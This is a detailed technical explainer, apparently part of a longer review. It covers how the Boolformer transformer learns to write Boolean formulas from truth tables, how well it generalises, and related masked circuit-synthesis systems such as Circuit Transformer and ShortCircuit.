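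The closest evidence comes from numerical symbolic regression, where the formulas contain real numbers. Designers have usually put much less thought into the data points than into the formulas. *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* (2025), for example, draws each input variable independently and uniformly from an interval. Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026) tested more realistic data in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment*. They drew inputs from a generator built to imitate real tables, with columns that depend on one another. They also chose constants to suit those inputs, added several kinds of noise and put all the values on a common scale.

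They compared models on twelve datasets, most of them from the real world. For each model, they measured the share of its error that the best method on the same dataset would have avoided. This share averaged 26.6% for the model trained with a conventional generator and 9.4% for the one trained on their realistic data. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded short formulas that fit well, lowered the conventional model's figure to 18.3%, still about twice that of the other model. Both models learned from formulas built with Lample and Charton's tree procedure, which Boolformer also uses, so the improvement came from the data attached to the formulas. However, the experiment changed several things at once, and two of them, the constants and the scaling, have no Boolean counterpart.

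When d'Ascoli and colleagues apply Boolformer to real datasets, they split each category into binary columns. A category with five classes, for example, becomes five columns, exactly one of which is 1 in each row. The random walk used to generate training rows flips each column independently, so its rows almost never follow this pattern. Real tables therefore regularly contain dependencies between columns that were practically absent from the training data.

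The training formulas could also be more realistic. Real circuits contain many adders, selectors and comparators because engineers build large designs from standard parts. ShortCircuit, a later transformer that designs circuits, is trained on pieces of real circuits. Such examples would make these common operations more likely under the prior, which should help with functions that people designed but might help less with those from gene networks or medical records. They would also be limited in number, whereas a random generator can produce as many as needed.

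The Boolformer paper still doesn't compare different ways of generating Boolean formulas for training. In 2023, d'Ascoli and colleagues mentioned generating examples from circuits as possible future work. The 2025 version still uses random trees and lists the generator's effect on the simplicity of the model's formulas as a question to investigate next.

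## How does the transformer read a truth table and write a formula?

Boolformer's encoder converts the rows of the truth table into vectors (lists of numbers), and its decoder uses those vectors to write a formula one token at a time. One of d'Ascoli and colleagues' examples, a 4-to-1 multiplexer, is small enough to follow from start to finish.

A multiplexer is a switch that passes on one of several signals. This one has four data inputs, x₀ to x₃, and two selector bits, s₀ and s₁, that determine which data input it outputs. When s₀ is 1 and s₁ is 0, for example, the output is x₁. With six inputs in total, the truth table has 64 rows.

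### The formula as a sequence

Boolformer's formula for the multiplexer is

(s₀ AND (s₁ OR x₁) AND (NOT s₁ OR x₃)) OR (NOT s₀ AND (s₁ OR x₀) AND (NOT s₁ OR x₂))

If s₀ is 1, the second half is 0, so only the first half matters. If s₀ is 1 and s₁ is 0, the bracket with x₃ is 1, which leaves x₁.

Each three-way AND counts as two gates, so the formula has 9 gates, 10 leaves and 3 NOTs. That makes 22 tokens, with each operator in front of its branches:

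OR AND s₀ AND OR s₁ x₁ OR NOT s₁ x₃ AND NOT s₀ AND OR s₁ x₀ OR NOT s₁ x₂

A reader can tell where each branch ends without brackets by counting the branches still missing. The count starts at 1. An AND or OR raises it by one, because it fills one missing branch and adds two. A NOT leaves it unchanged, and a variable lowers it by one. In this sequence the count drops to 1 after x₃, where the first half ends, and reaches 0 at the final x₂. As Lample and Charton point out, trees and such sequences correspond one to one. Ordinary notation with a pair of brackets around every gate except the outermost would need 16 more tokens.

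### The table as a set of vectors

The obvious way to give a transformer a truth table is to use one token per bit. A ten-variable table would then take 1,024 rows × 11 bits = 11,264 tokens. The encoder relates every token to every other, so each layer would process about 127 million pairs.

Boolformer compresses each row of the truth table into a single embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. The method comes from Kamienny and colleagues, whose numerical data would otherwise have taken 6,600 tokens for 200 points with ten inputs each.

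The compression is linear, so each column in effect has one learned vector for 0 and another for 1, and a row's embedding is the sum of the vectors for its bits. Even the noisy version has at most 120 input columns, so the embedding's 512 numbers are enough to keep every possible row distinct.

In the noiseless regime, the network receives only the rows with the rarer output, plus a marker for which output that is. This loses no information, because every missing row has the other output. A ten-variable table therefore needs at most 512 row embeddings, which cuts the number of token pairs by a factor of 484 compared with one token per bit. The multiplexer outputs 1 on half of its 64 rows, so it needs 32 embeddings. The shortcut doesn't work for incomplete tables, where a missing row could have either output.

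Attention, the operation that relates the embeddings to one another, ignores their order. Language models add positional embeddings, which are vectors that encode each token's place, because word order matters. Boolformer's encoder has none, because shuffling the rows of a truth table doesn't change the function. The multiplexer's 32 rows can be arranged in about 10^35 orders, and the network treats them all alike without having to learn that they are equivalent. The network can also accept more rows than it received in training. On two real datasets, the noisy model often kept improving beyond its training limit of 300 rows.

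The order of the columns does matter, because the network has to distinguish the variables. Reordering the multiplexer's six input columns changes only the variable names in the correct formula. Boolformer has to learn to make this change from examples, because its architecture doesn't guarantee it.

### From vectors to tokens

The encoder and decoder each have eight layers, with 16 attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers throughout. The network has about 60 million parameters.

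In each encoder layer, every head calculates how much weight each row should give to every other row, then mixes their vectors using those weights. A head could, for example, link rows that differ in a single bit, the comparison that Quine and McCluskey's procedure starts with. It is harder to tell what the trained heads do. For four-bit parity, d'Ascoli and colleagues show a head in the seventh layer that links rows that differ in every bit, such as 0011 and 1100. Two such four-bit rows always have the same parity, so the link could be useful, but an attention map alone doesn't show that the network relies on it.

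The decoder computes the probabilities for each new token from the encoded rows and the tokens it has already written. Unlike the encoder, it uses positional embeddings, because `AND x NOT y` and `AND y NOT x` represent different functions.

### A loss that compares spelling

During training, the network receives a table and the first few tokens of the target formula, and calculates probabilities for the next token. It does this for every position in the formula. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the cross-entropy:

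loss = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2) − … − log p(last token),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct token, given the table and the target's earlier tokens. If it gives 90% to each of the multiplexer's 22 tokens, the whole sequence has a probability of only 0.9²², or about 10%. An optimiser called AdamW adjusts the weights after each batch of 1,024 examples.

This loss rewards only the target's exact sequence of tokens, even when a different sequence is also correct. For example, swapping the two halves of the multiplexer formula gives another correct formula, but it matches the original at only 9 of the 22 positions. Replacing the final x₂ with x₀ leaves 21 tokens unchanged, but the resulting formula gives the wrong output on 8 of the 64 rows.

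Suppose the third token of the target is s₀, and the network gives 50% probability each to s₀ and to NOT, which begins the swapped version. Both choices can lead to a correct formula, but the loss is the same as if the network had given the second 50% to a symbol that makes a correct formula impossible.

Swapping branches alone gives 2⁹ = 512 ways to write this formula. The simplifier doesn't reduce these to one standard form, so some of the loss comes from choices that no network could predict. The loss would not fall to zero even if every formula the network wrote were correct.

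In training, the earlier tokens always come from the target, but in use they come from the network itself, so one early mistake can put it in a situation that never came up in training.

Otte and colleagues add a reinforcement learning stage for numerical formulas, which addresses both problems because it rewards the network's own attempts, 128 per dataset, without a target formula. For a network with 94 million parameters, this reduced the average share of avoidable error from 10.0% to 7.4% and the average length of its expressions from 37 nodes to 27. *SymbolicLM* (2026) also adds rewards after ordinary training, on the grounds that token-level supervision is not enough. However, one of these rewards is for matching the target's structure, so a correct answer in a different form can still miss that reward.

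Boolformer's training has no reward-based stage, although a reward would be easy to define in the noiseless regime, where a program can check any formula against the complete table.

### Choosing among ten candidates

D'Ascoli and colleagues have the trained network write ten candidate formulas for the same table. The network draws each token at random according to the probabilities it calculated, so the candidates usually differ. A program then evaluates each candidate on the given rows and ranks them by how many outputs they get right. For a ten-variable table, this takes at most 10,240 evaluations.

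The ranking treats all correct formulas alike, which partly makes up for the weakness of the loss. If the network gives correct formulas a combined probability of 20%, ten independent attempts include at least one of them 89% of the time, whether that 20% belongs to one formula or is spread over 512.

With a complete table, the ranking also shows whether the best candidate is correct. (Some later systems restrict the decoder so that it can't write an incorrect formula.) With noisy data, a good fit is weaker evidence, because the program ranks the candidates on the same rows that the encoder received, and a formula that reproduces the errors in those rows can beat the correct one. Otte and colleagues reduce this risk by subtracting a size penalty from each candidate's score.

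In 2023, d'Ascoli and colleagues mostly used beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial sequences (they usually kept ten), extends each by one token, and again keeps only the best. D'Ascoli's team considered it the best method for both quality and diversity, but Kamienny and colleagues had found it much worse than sampling for numerical formulas, because it tended to return the same expression with slightly different constants.

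Boolean formulas have no constants, but the beam candidates can still be redundant. For a comparator of two-bit numbers, Boolformer's top eight candidates were all correct and differed only in how they were written. This redundancy is harmless when the answer is right, but on a harder function, eight versions of the same wrong answer would be no better than one.

### Changes since 2023

The 2025 version keeps the original architecture but changes much of what surrounds it:

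| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder input, noiseless regime | All rows | Rows with the rarer output, plus a marker |
| Row compression | Small two-layer network | Linear map |
| Batch size | 128 | 1,024 |
| Training hardware | One A100 GPU, about three days | Four H100 GPUs, about one day |
| Main decoding method | Beam search | Random sampling |

The claims about circuit design have also become more modest. In 2023, d'Ascoli and colleagues wrote that transformers "could potentially provide valuable insights for circuit design". They still compare the noiseless task to logic synthesis, the design of small circuits for a given function, but no longer present circuit design as a useful application.

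### Why didn't larger versions do better?

D'Ascoli and colleagues also trained versions with 110 million and 450 million parameters, but these performed little better. Lample and Charton similarly found that networks larger than their six-layer model did no better at integration and differential equations.

Other work has found clear benefits from scale. In *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression*, Otte, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 6.5 to 93 million parameters on numerical formulas. As training computation grew about a thousandfold, the share of problems solved exactly rose from about 3% to 60%, with no sign of levelling off.

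The two results are compatible. The largest network in the scaling study is smaller than the 110-million-parameter Boolformer, so the improvement could fade at larger sizes. The study's test problems also reused expressions from training, with new constants and data, so the larger networks may have done better partly by memorising more of the 100,000 expressions. Memorisation would help Boolformer less, since its generator rarely produces the same function of seven or more variables twice.

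Several hypotheses could explain Boolformer's plateau. The simplest is that the 60-million-parameter model already solves most of the generator's noiseless problems, which leaves little room for improvement.

The larger versions may also have needed different training. In the scaling study, the best learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and batch size both grew with the network, and the best amount of data was about 15 formula tokens per parameter. By that ratio, a network with 450 million parameters needs 6.75 billion tokens, which is about 34 million formulas if every one has the maximum of 200 tokens, and several times as many if they are typically shorter. If the larger Boolformers used the small model's settings or were trained on too few examples, their results are weak evidence of what larger networks can achieve.

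The training targets could matter too. Otte and colleagues removed duplicates and put equivalent expressions into one standard form before the scaling study. Boolformer's targets are less uniform, so a larger network may use some of its extra capacity to learn which equivalent forms the simplifier tends to produce, without making its formulas more accurate.

A deeper limit could come from writing formulas token by token. Suppose the decoder has written the first 21 tokens of the multiplexer formula. Only x₂ completes it correctly. To find x₂ by checking, the network would have to evaluate the formula with each of the six variables in the last position and compare the results with the table, all in a single pass through its layers. *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers can't solve the numerical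 version of this problem for expressions of every length, even if their width grows polynomially. The proof assumes a standard conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which implies that circuits of fixed depth can't evaluate arbitrarily long Boolean formulas, even with gates that take majority votes.

A similar limit is therefore plausible for Boolformer, and making the network wider would not remove it. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular network starts to fail. Boolformer's formulas have at most 200 tokens, so a network with enough layers could in principle still do the check.

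## Does it find correct formulas for functions it has never seen?

Boolformer usually finds correct formulas for new functions if they come from the generator that produced its training examples. D'Ascoli and colleagues drew 10,000 formulas from this generator, gave the network each complete truth table, and sorted the results by number of variables and gates. They report high accuracy throughout, including for functions of ten variables. In a separate test on 3,000 formulas, Boolformer achieved perfect recovery on 96.5%.

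Perfect recovery means that the predicted formula agrees with the target on every row, even if the two formulas look quite different. A single wrong row out of 1,024 counts as a failure. Accuracy, the share of rows that a formula gets right, can be high even when recovery fails. If the target is the AND of ten variables, a formula that always outputs 0 has an accuracy of 99.9%. The two measures also diverge for numerical formulas. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* tests several models on 144 known equations. Of the four pre-trained transformers, Kamienny and colleagues' network was the most accurate, but it recovered almost none of the equations exactly.

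The 96.5% includes many easy cases, because the number of variables was spread evenly from one to ten. But Boolformer failed on only 105 formulas, so even if all of those had seven or more variables, it would still have solved roughly 90% of the formulas in that range.

### Could it have memorised the answers?

The model could have memorised formulas for small functions. Only 65,536 functions of four variables exist, and training takes at least 65,000 batches of 1,024 examples, or more than 66 million examples. There are 4.3 billion functions of five variables, but that alone doesn't rule out memorisation, because the generator produces some functions far more often than others.

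D'Ascoli and colleagues measured how often the generator repeats a function. For each number of variables below ten, they sampled up to 100 different functions from the generator and counted how often each one's exact truth table appeared in 300,000 examples. The average count fell exponentially as the number of variables grew, and reached zero at seven. They conclude that a function of seven or more variables typically appears at most once during training.

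The test doesn't quite establish that, because it covered only 300,000 examples, less than half a percent of the training run. If none of 100 functions turns up in a sample of that size, the true average could still be as high as 0.03 appearances per function, or almost seven over the full run. But repeats should be much rarer with eight, nine or ten variables, where Boolformer still does well. The network also has only about 60 million parameters, fewer than the number of formulas it trained on, so it has little room to store a lookup table.

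A function that the test counts as new may differ from a training function only in the names of its variables, as x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) differs from x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₂). In *Minimal Boolean Formulas* (2011), Russ Cox describes how he and Alex Healy grouped the 4.3 billion five-variable functions into 616,126 classes, treating functions as equivalent if they differ only by reordering the inputs, negating some of them or negating the output. About a tenth of Boolformer's training examples have five variables, so if these were spread evenly, the network would have seen each class about ten times. With six variables there are more than 200 trillion classes, so the network can have seen only a tiny fraction of them.

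Boolformer could also rely on familiar tree structures. *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* examines this problem in the numerical network of Biggio and colleagues. Most of the expressions that network wrote were copied from its training set, and it fitted the data poorly when the correct expression had a tree structure missing from training. Boolformer has less opportunity to copy, because its generator draws a new formula for every example. But d'Ascoli and colleagues did not test whether Boolformer can still write certain tree structures after they are removed from its training data. Their results rule out lookup as the explanation for its success on large functions, but they don't rule out reliance on familiar tree structures.

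### Usually shorter than ESPRESSO's formulas, but longer on average

To see how short Boolformer's correct formulas were, d'Ascoli and colleagues ran ESPRESSO, a DNF minimiser from the 1980s, on the same 3,000 functions. They compared the two programs' formulas for the 2,895 functions that Boolformer got right. Boolformer's formula was shorter more often than ESPRESSO's, especially for functions with many variables, but Boolformer's formulas were longer on average.

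Boolformer can give the shorter formula more often and still have the longer average, because a few very long formulas are enough to raise an average. When the network misses the short formula, it sometimes writes an extremely long one. For example, if Boolformer needs 10 gates and ESPRESSO 12 on each of nine functions, but Boolformer needs 60 and ESPRESSO 20 on a tenth, Boolformer gives the shorter formula nine times out of ten but averages 15 gates to ESPRESSO's 12.8. A user can easily deal with this by running both programs and keeping the shorter correct formula. Boolformer took 0.06 seconds per formula and ESPRESSO 3.16, although d'Ascoli and colleagues note that only Boolformer used a GPU.

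The comparison favours Boolformer in two ways. First, it leaves out Boolformer's failures, which probably removes some of the hardest functions, whereas ESPRESSO always returns a correct formula. Second, ESPRESSO can produce only DNFs, which can be many times longer than nested formulas. This restriction matters more on these test functions because they all come from random nested formulas short enough to pass the 200-token limit, so each has a fairly short nested formula but may have no short DNF.

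A fairer comparison would use a program that can also produce nested formulas. Even a simple program that factored shared variables out of ESPRESSO's terms would probably narrow the gap. D'Ascoli and colleagues write that ESPRESSO was the closest comparison they could find, because most modern tools focus on functions with several outputs and use and-inverter graphs (AIGs), which they describe as more restrictive than formulas. But the lack of OR gates isn't a real limitation, since an AIG can replace each OR with one AND gate and inverters.

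The comparison shows that Boolformer isn't merely copying rows of the truth table, because a formula shorter than every DNF for the same function has to be nested.

### Where it breaks down

D'Ascoli and colleagues also tested Boolformer on well-known functions, adding inputs until it failed. For these tests, they used beam search with 100 candidates instead of the usual ten random samples.

| Function | Most inputs solved, as reported |
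|---|---|
| Comparator | 10 |
| Multiplication | 6 |
| Majority (1 if more than half the inputs are 1) | 5 |
| Parity | 4 |
| Random function (a coin flip for each row) | 4 |

The comparator never failed, even at ten inputs, the most the network accepts. The figure for multiplication is too high, because Boolformer gets every bit of the product right only for 2-bit numbers. For two 3-bit numbers, which have six input bits between them, one of the six output bits is wrong on 5% of the rows. Many of the failed formulas are nearly correct. With six inputs, the majority formula is wrong on four of the 64 rows, or 6%.

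According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, Boolformer typically finds an exact formula when one with fewer than 100 gates exists, and fails beyond that. In 2023, they put the limit at 50 gates and listed the same failure points.

Cox and Healy computed the size of the smallest formula for every function of five variables. None needs more than 28 gates, and 98% need 20 or fewer, which is inconsistent with both thresholds. When Boolformer fails on random functions of five variables, it is therefore failing to find formulas far smaller than either threshold.

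Parity is another counterexample. A formula for five-bit parity can XOR two of the bits (4 leaves), take the parity of the other three (10 leaves), and XOR the two results. The final XOR uses each result twice, so the formula has 28 leaves and 27 gates. Even the row-by-row DNF, with 16 terms of five literals, would just fit within the 200-token limit, since its 79 gates, 80 variables and 40 NOTs add up to 199 tokens.

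Boolformer can write formulas of up to roughly 100 gates, but it also fails on many functions with much shorter formulas. The training distribution explains these failures better than the length limit does. The generator strongly favours functions with very short formulas, while most functions of five variables need between 12 and 20 gates. A random five-variable function is therefore unlike most of the training examples, even though its truth table has only 32 rows. A new formula from the generator resembles those examples even when its table has 1,024 rows.

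D'Ascoli and colleagues also point out that parity is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn. That result is about networks that learn a single function gradually from examples of its inputs and outputs. Boolformer receives the parity table as input and isn't trained on it, so the result may not apply. It also wouldn't explain why random functions become too hard at the same size.

### Four-bit parity, gate by gate

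Parity is a useful test of how short Boolformer's formulas are, because theorists know the smallest possible size both with and without reuse of intermediate results.

With reuse, four-bit parity takes 9 gates, three for each of three XORs. Rossman (2019), in *Gate elimination and formula lower bounds*, presents Schnorr's 1974 proof that no circuit can do better. Every circuit has a gate g that takes only input variables, say x and y. The proof then finds two more gates:

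1. The variable x must also go into a second gate, h. If it didn't, some value of y would fix the output of g, and x would no longer affect the result. That can't happen in parity, where every input always matters.
2. Gate h can't be the final gate, because some value of x fixes the output of h, and the whole circuit would then be constant. So h leads into a third gate.

Setting x to the value that fixes h makes all three gates unnecessary. The remaining circuit computes the parity of the other three bits, or its negation, so repeating the argument removes three more gates, and then another three. The original circuit therefore had at least 9 gates. Carmosino and colleagues prove that every circuit of this minimum size is a tree of XOR blocks, some possibly negated.

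Without reuse, the minimum is 15 gates. Cox gives a formula of this size:

((x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND NOT x₄) OR (NOT x₃ AND x₄))

AND

((x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) OR (NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄))

The first half is true if x₁ differs from x₂ or x₃ differs from x₄. The second half is true if at least one of those pairs matches. Both halves are true when exactly one pair differs, which is when the number of 1s is odd. Each half has 7 gates, and the AND joining them brings the total to 15.

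The proof that 15 is the minimum uses Khrapchenko's method. Choose some rows on which the output is 0 and some on which it is 1. Count the pairs, one row from each group, that differ in a single bit. The score is

(number of pairs)² / (rows with 0 × rows with 1).

A single literal scores at most 1, because each row has at most one partner that differs from it only in that variable. Joining two formulas with an AND or OR gives at most the sum of their highest scores. Any formula for a function therefore has at least as many leaves as the function's score. Four-bit parity is 0 on eight rows and 1 on the other eight, and each row has four neighbours in the opposite group. That makes 32 pairs and a score of 32² / (8 × 8) = 16, so a formula for four-bit parity needs at least 16 leaves and therefore at least 15 gates.

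The plain DNF is about twice as long. Parity is 1 on eight rows, and any two of them differ in at least two bits, so no terms can merge. Eight terms of four literals make 32 leaves and 31 gates. Wolfram Science's *Boolean formula sizes* explains that no function of the same variables needs more terms than parity. Only 26 of the 65,536 functions of four variables need eight terms.

D'Ascoli and colleagues report that Boolformer uses 35 gates, which is more than the DNF.

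| Four-bit parity | Gates |
|---|---|
| Smallest circuit, with reuse | 9 |
| Smallest formula, without reuse | 15 |
| DNF | 31 |
| Boolformer, as reported | 35 |

The network's formula uses 35 gates, compared with 9 when intermediate results can be reused. The lack of reuse accounts for only 6 of the 26 extra gates. The other 20 are there because the network did not find a shorter formula. The paper, however, gives the comparison of 35 with 9 as an example of how many gates are added when intermediate results are not reused.

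The figure of 35 may be out of date, since it appears in both the 2023 and 2025 versions although d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained the model in between. The 2023 version also prints Boolformer's formulas for the sum of four bits. The lowest bit of that sum is four-bit parity, because it is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. The printed formula for it is correct and has 26 leaves, hence 25 gates. By that count, the network adds 10 extra gates, still more than the 6 that the format adds.

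Adding an XOR gate to Boolformer's vocabulary would help with both problems. Four-bit parity would then take three gates, and no intermediate result would need to be reused. According to Cox, allowing XOR also lowers the most gates any five-variable function needs from 28 to 12. But a network would still have to learn when to use the new gate.

### More variables than in training

D'Ascoli and colleagues also tested whether the noisy version of the model could write formulas with more variables than any in its training data, where formulas have at most six active variables. They gave it complete truth tables for the AND and the OR of seven or more variables. It succeeded with seven. With eight or more, it wrote the AND or OR of only the first seven.

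The AND of eight variables takes only seven gates and 15 tokens, so length in tokens was not the obstacle. Noise in the training data may have contributed. The AND of the first seven variables agrees with the AND of all eight on 255 of the 256 rows, and this network was trained on tables with about 5% of their outputs wrong on average, so ignoring one odd row would often have been sensible. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because with seven variables the network could have left one out and got only one row in 128 wrong, and it didn't. A cleaner test would use complete, correct tables for training as well, train on formulas that contain at most eight of the ten variables, and then test on formulas with nine or ten.

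D'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that adding a few longer examples to the training data might fix the problem, but they have not tested this. Adding examples would not let the model use variables beyond its highest-numbered one, because it has no tokens for them.

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) describes a hand-built transformer with just 280 parameters that provably evaluates Boolean formulas of any length. Evaluating a given formula is easier than Boolformer's task, which is to find a formula from a truth table.

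### What "generalises" means here

Boolformer can usually solve new problems from the generator it trained on, with formulas of up to about 100 gates. Some of the numerical networks in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* recover fewer equations when the data points come from a different range than in training, even if the equations stay the same. Boolformer doesn't have this difficulty in the noiseless regime, because a complete truth table always contains the same input rows and only the function can be unfamiliar.

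How well Boolformer does on functions from an unfamiliar source depends on the source. It can't solve typical random functions of five variables, but it finds an exact formula for the 5-bit comparator, which has ten variables.

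## Can a formula be guaranteed correct or made shorter?

Given a complete truth table of ten variables, a program can check any formula Boolformer writes against all 1,024 rows and catch every error. But checking doesn't prevent errors. If all ten candidates fail, the user has only wrong formulas and can't tell which token made each one wrong. Two systems from 2024 change how the network writes so that every circuit it completes is correct, and both add a search for smaller circuits. They output and-inverter graphs (AIGs), which, unlike Boolformer's formulas, can reuse intermediate results.

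### Building from the output down

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Circuit Transformer*, check the circuit after every token instead of at the end. A half-written circuit has gaps, so they introduce a third value, U for "unknown", and give it to every unfinished part. The rules follow from what the missing part could still change:

- NOT U = U.
- 0 AND U = 0, because the result is 0 whatever the missing part turns out to be.
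- 1 AND U = U, and U AND U = U.

A program evaluates the partial circuit on each row of the truth table. If the output is already 0 or 1, it must match the table. If the output is U, it can still become either 0 or 1. Before the network picks its next token, a mask sets to zero the probability of every token that would cause a mismatch.

Li and colleagues write each circuit from the output down to the inputs. A circuit written from the inputs up has no output until its last gate, so it couldn't be compared with the truth table before then.

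One of their examples has three inputs and outputs 1 on only two rows, x₂x₁x₀ = 001 and 111. The network has eight tokens for it: each input, each inverted input, AND, and NAND (an AND followed by a NOT). The table below steps through one correct way to write the circuit, with a question mark where the next token goes. AND and NAND are available at every step, so the third column lists only the inputs the mask allows.

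| Step | Circuit so far | Inputs let through | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? | none | AND |
| 2 | AND(?, U) | x₀ | x₀ |
| 3 | AND(x₀, ?) | none | AND |
| 4 | AND(x₀, AND(?, U)) | x₀ | NAND |
| 5 | AND(x₀, AND(NAND(?, U), U)) | all six | x₁ |
| 6 | AND(x₀, AND(NAND(x₁, ?), U)) | NOT x₀, NOT x₁, NOT x₂ | NOT x₂ |
| 7 | AND(x₀, AND(NAND(x₁, NOT x₂), ?)) | none | NAND |
| 8 | AND(x₀, AND(NAND(x₁, NOT x₂), NAND(?, U))) | x₀, NOT x₁, x₂ | NOT x₁ |
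| 9 | AND(x₀, AND(NAND(x₁, NOT x₂), NAND(NOT x₁, ?))) | x₂ | x₂ |

At step 1, no single input works, because none has the same column of 0s and 1s as the output. At step 2, any input to the AND must be 1 on both 001 and 111, and only x₀ is. At step 9, the last input must be 0 on row 001 and 1 on row 101, which leaves x₂. The circuit has four gates and outputs 1 when x₀ is 1 and x₁ equals x₂.

At the last step only one input is correct, as at the end of the multiplexer formula, but here an ordinary program finds it instead of the network. The mask doesn't check whether a token is sensible, so the network still has to avoid redundant ones. At step 4, for example, the mask allows x₀, although a second x₀ would only repeat a condition that is already there.

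The decoder can't reach a dead end. Replacing an unknown part with a gate that has two unknown inputs changes no row's value, so AND and NAND are always safe. Each unknown part also appears only once in the tree, so wherever the output is U, both 0 and 1 are still possible and some continuation is correct. That continuation may be long, and Li and colleagues stop the network at 200 tokens, so the decoder can fail only by running out of tokens.

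### How much the mask helps

Unlike Boolformer, Circuit Transformer takes an existing circuit as input, and Li and colleagues trained it to write a smaller one that computes the same function. A user who has only a truth table must first build a circuit with another tool. The mask requires only the truth table, though, and Boolformer also writes its formulas from the root down, so the same mask would in principle work for Boolformer.

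Li and colleagues built the training set from 15 million random circuits with eight inputs and two outputs. They produced the target for each circuit by running resyn2, a standard sequence of size-reducing steps in ABC, an open-source circuit design program. They tested the 88-million-parameter network on 10,240 new random circuits and 10,240 pieces of circuits from a 2023 design contest.

None of the finished circuits was wrong, but the network ran out of tokens on 1.14% of the random circuits and 4.76% of the contest pieces. When Li and colleagues removed the mask, the same network failed on 2.59% and 6.56%, almost always by writing a circuit for a different function. So the mask prevented a little over half of the failures on random circuits and about a quarter on the contest pieces. This is a useful but modest gain, because a check at the end would have caught the wrong circuits anyway,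 and the user could then have kept the original. The mask takes only 6% of the running time at this size, but the time it needs more than doubles with each extra input because the program has to evaluate every row of the truth table.

Correctness also makes it easier to search for smaller circuits. Li and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which completes many trial circuits and lets the results of earlier trials guide later ones. A trial loses one point per gate, with a refund when two gates turn out to compute the same function and can be merged. At each position, the search takes the token with the highest value of

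Q + P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average score of the trials that used this token here, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of trials that reached this position, and n is the number that then used this token. The first term favours tokens that have led to small circuits. The second favours tokens that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Without the mask, many trials would end in a wrong circuit whose size meant nothing.

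| Average number of gates | Random circuits | Contest pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 25.83 | 18.01 |
| resyn2 | 14.56 | 16.82 |
| Circuit Transformer | 14.79 | 17.17 |
| Circuit Transformer, 100 trials | 13.73 | 16.73 |

For each failure, these averages use the circuit's original size. Without search, the network does slightly worse than the tool it learned from. With 100 trials, it does better on average, and its circuit is strictly smaller than resyn2's for 47% of the random circuits and 27% of the contest pieces. The 100 trials take about two seconds per circuit, while resyn2 takes about a hundredth of a second.

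### Larger circuits and looser guarantees

If search finds circuits smaller than the training targets, those circuits can become the next targets. *Logic Synthesis with Generative Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains Circuit Transformer this way over several rounds, so that it no longer depends on imitating ABC. The paper also applies the model to large designs by replacing one small piece at a time with a smaller version.

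The method has to work in pieces because the network outputs a tree. A gate that feeds two others must appear twice in the sequence, along with everything below it, and the program merges the copies afterwards. Four-bit parity, for instance, needs 15 gates as a tree, which merging can then bring closer to the 9-gate circuit. On a single high-end graphics card, the team could train a model for circuits of up to about 30 AND gates.

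The network also has some freedom when it replaces a piece of a larger design, because some input combinations may never reach that piece or may not affect the final output. The replacement can differ from the original on those rows of the truth table, as long as the whole design still computes the same function. Most replacement methods require the two pieces to match exactly, but a mask can exclude the rows that don't matter.

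*GTAC* (2026) relaxes the requirement further. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the mask blocks only tokens that would push the circuit over that limit. The aim is smaller hardware for applications that can tolerate an occasional wrong output. *GTAC* also shortens the encoder's input by describing each shared gate without duplicating everything below it.

A strict mask would be a bad idea for noisy data. If 5% of a table's outputs are wrong, a mask that requires a perfect match forces the network to reproduce those errors, usually by adding gates. An error allowance like *GTAC*'s would work better, but *GTAC* starts from an exact circuit, which someone with noisy observations doesn't have.

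### Building from the inputs up

The network in *ShortCircuit* (Tsaras, Grosnit and colleagues, 2024) builds a circuit in the opposite direction, from the inputs upwards, one AND gate at a time. Like Boolformer, it reads a truth table. It represents each signal by its own truth table, which lists the signal's value on every row.

For the three-input function above, with the rows in order from 000 to 111, the network starts with

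x₀ = 01010101, x₁ = 00110011, x₂ = 00001111

and has to reach the target 01000001. Four gates are enough:

1. A = x₁ AND NOT x₂ = 00110000
2. B = NOT x₁ AND x₂ = 00001100
3. C = NOT A AND NOT B = 11000011
4. D = x₀ AND C = 01000001

This takes four decisions instead of nine tokens. A gate can also feed any number of later gates without adding steps, so four-bit parity would take nine steps. The process ends when a new gate's table equals the target or its opposite, which an inverter can fix. A finished circuit is therefore always correct, as with Circuit Transformer, but the network may reach its gate limit before it finds a match.

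The drawback is that the network has more options to choose from with each gate it adds. For each gate, it chooses two existing signals and whether to invert each. Eight inputs give 28 pairs with four inversion choices each, so there are 112 possible first gates. Once the circuit has ten gates, there are 612 possibilities for the next one.

Boolformer's encoder ignores the order of the rows but not that of the columns. ShortCircuit, in contrast, treats the signals as an unordered set, but the order of the rows within each signal's table affects its calculations. Tsaras and colleagues considered that making the network ignore row order would take too much computation, so they shuffle the rows of half the training examples instead.

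The first of two training stages uses 1.8 million small circuits cut from 20 designs in a public collection, which include adders, multipliers and memory controllers. To cut out a piece, a program starts at one gate, takes its two inputs as the edge of the piece, and keeps replacing a random signal on the edge with the two inputs of the gate that produces it, until the edge has eight signals. The pieces average about ten gates, and the network learns to rebuild them one gate at a time.

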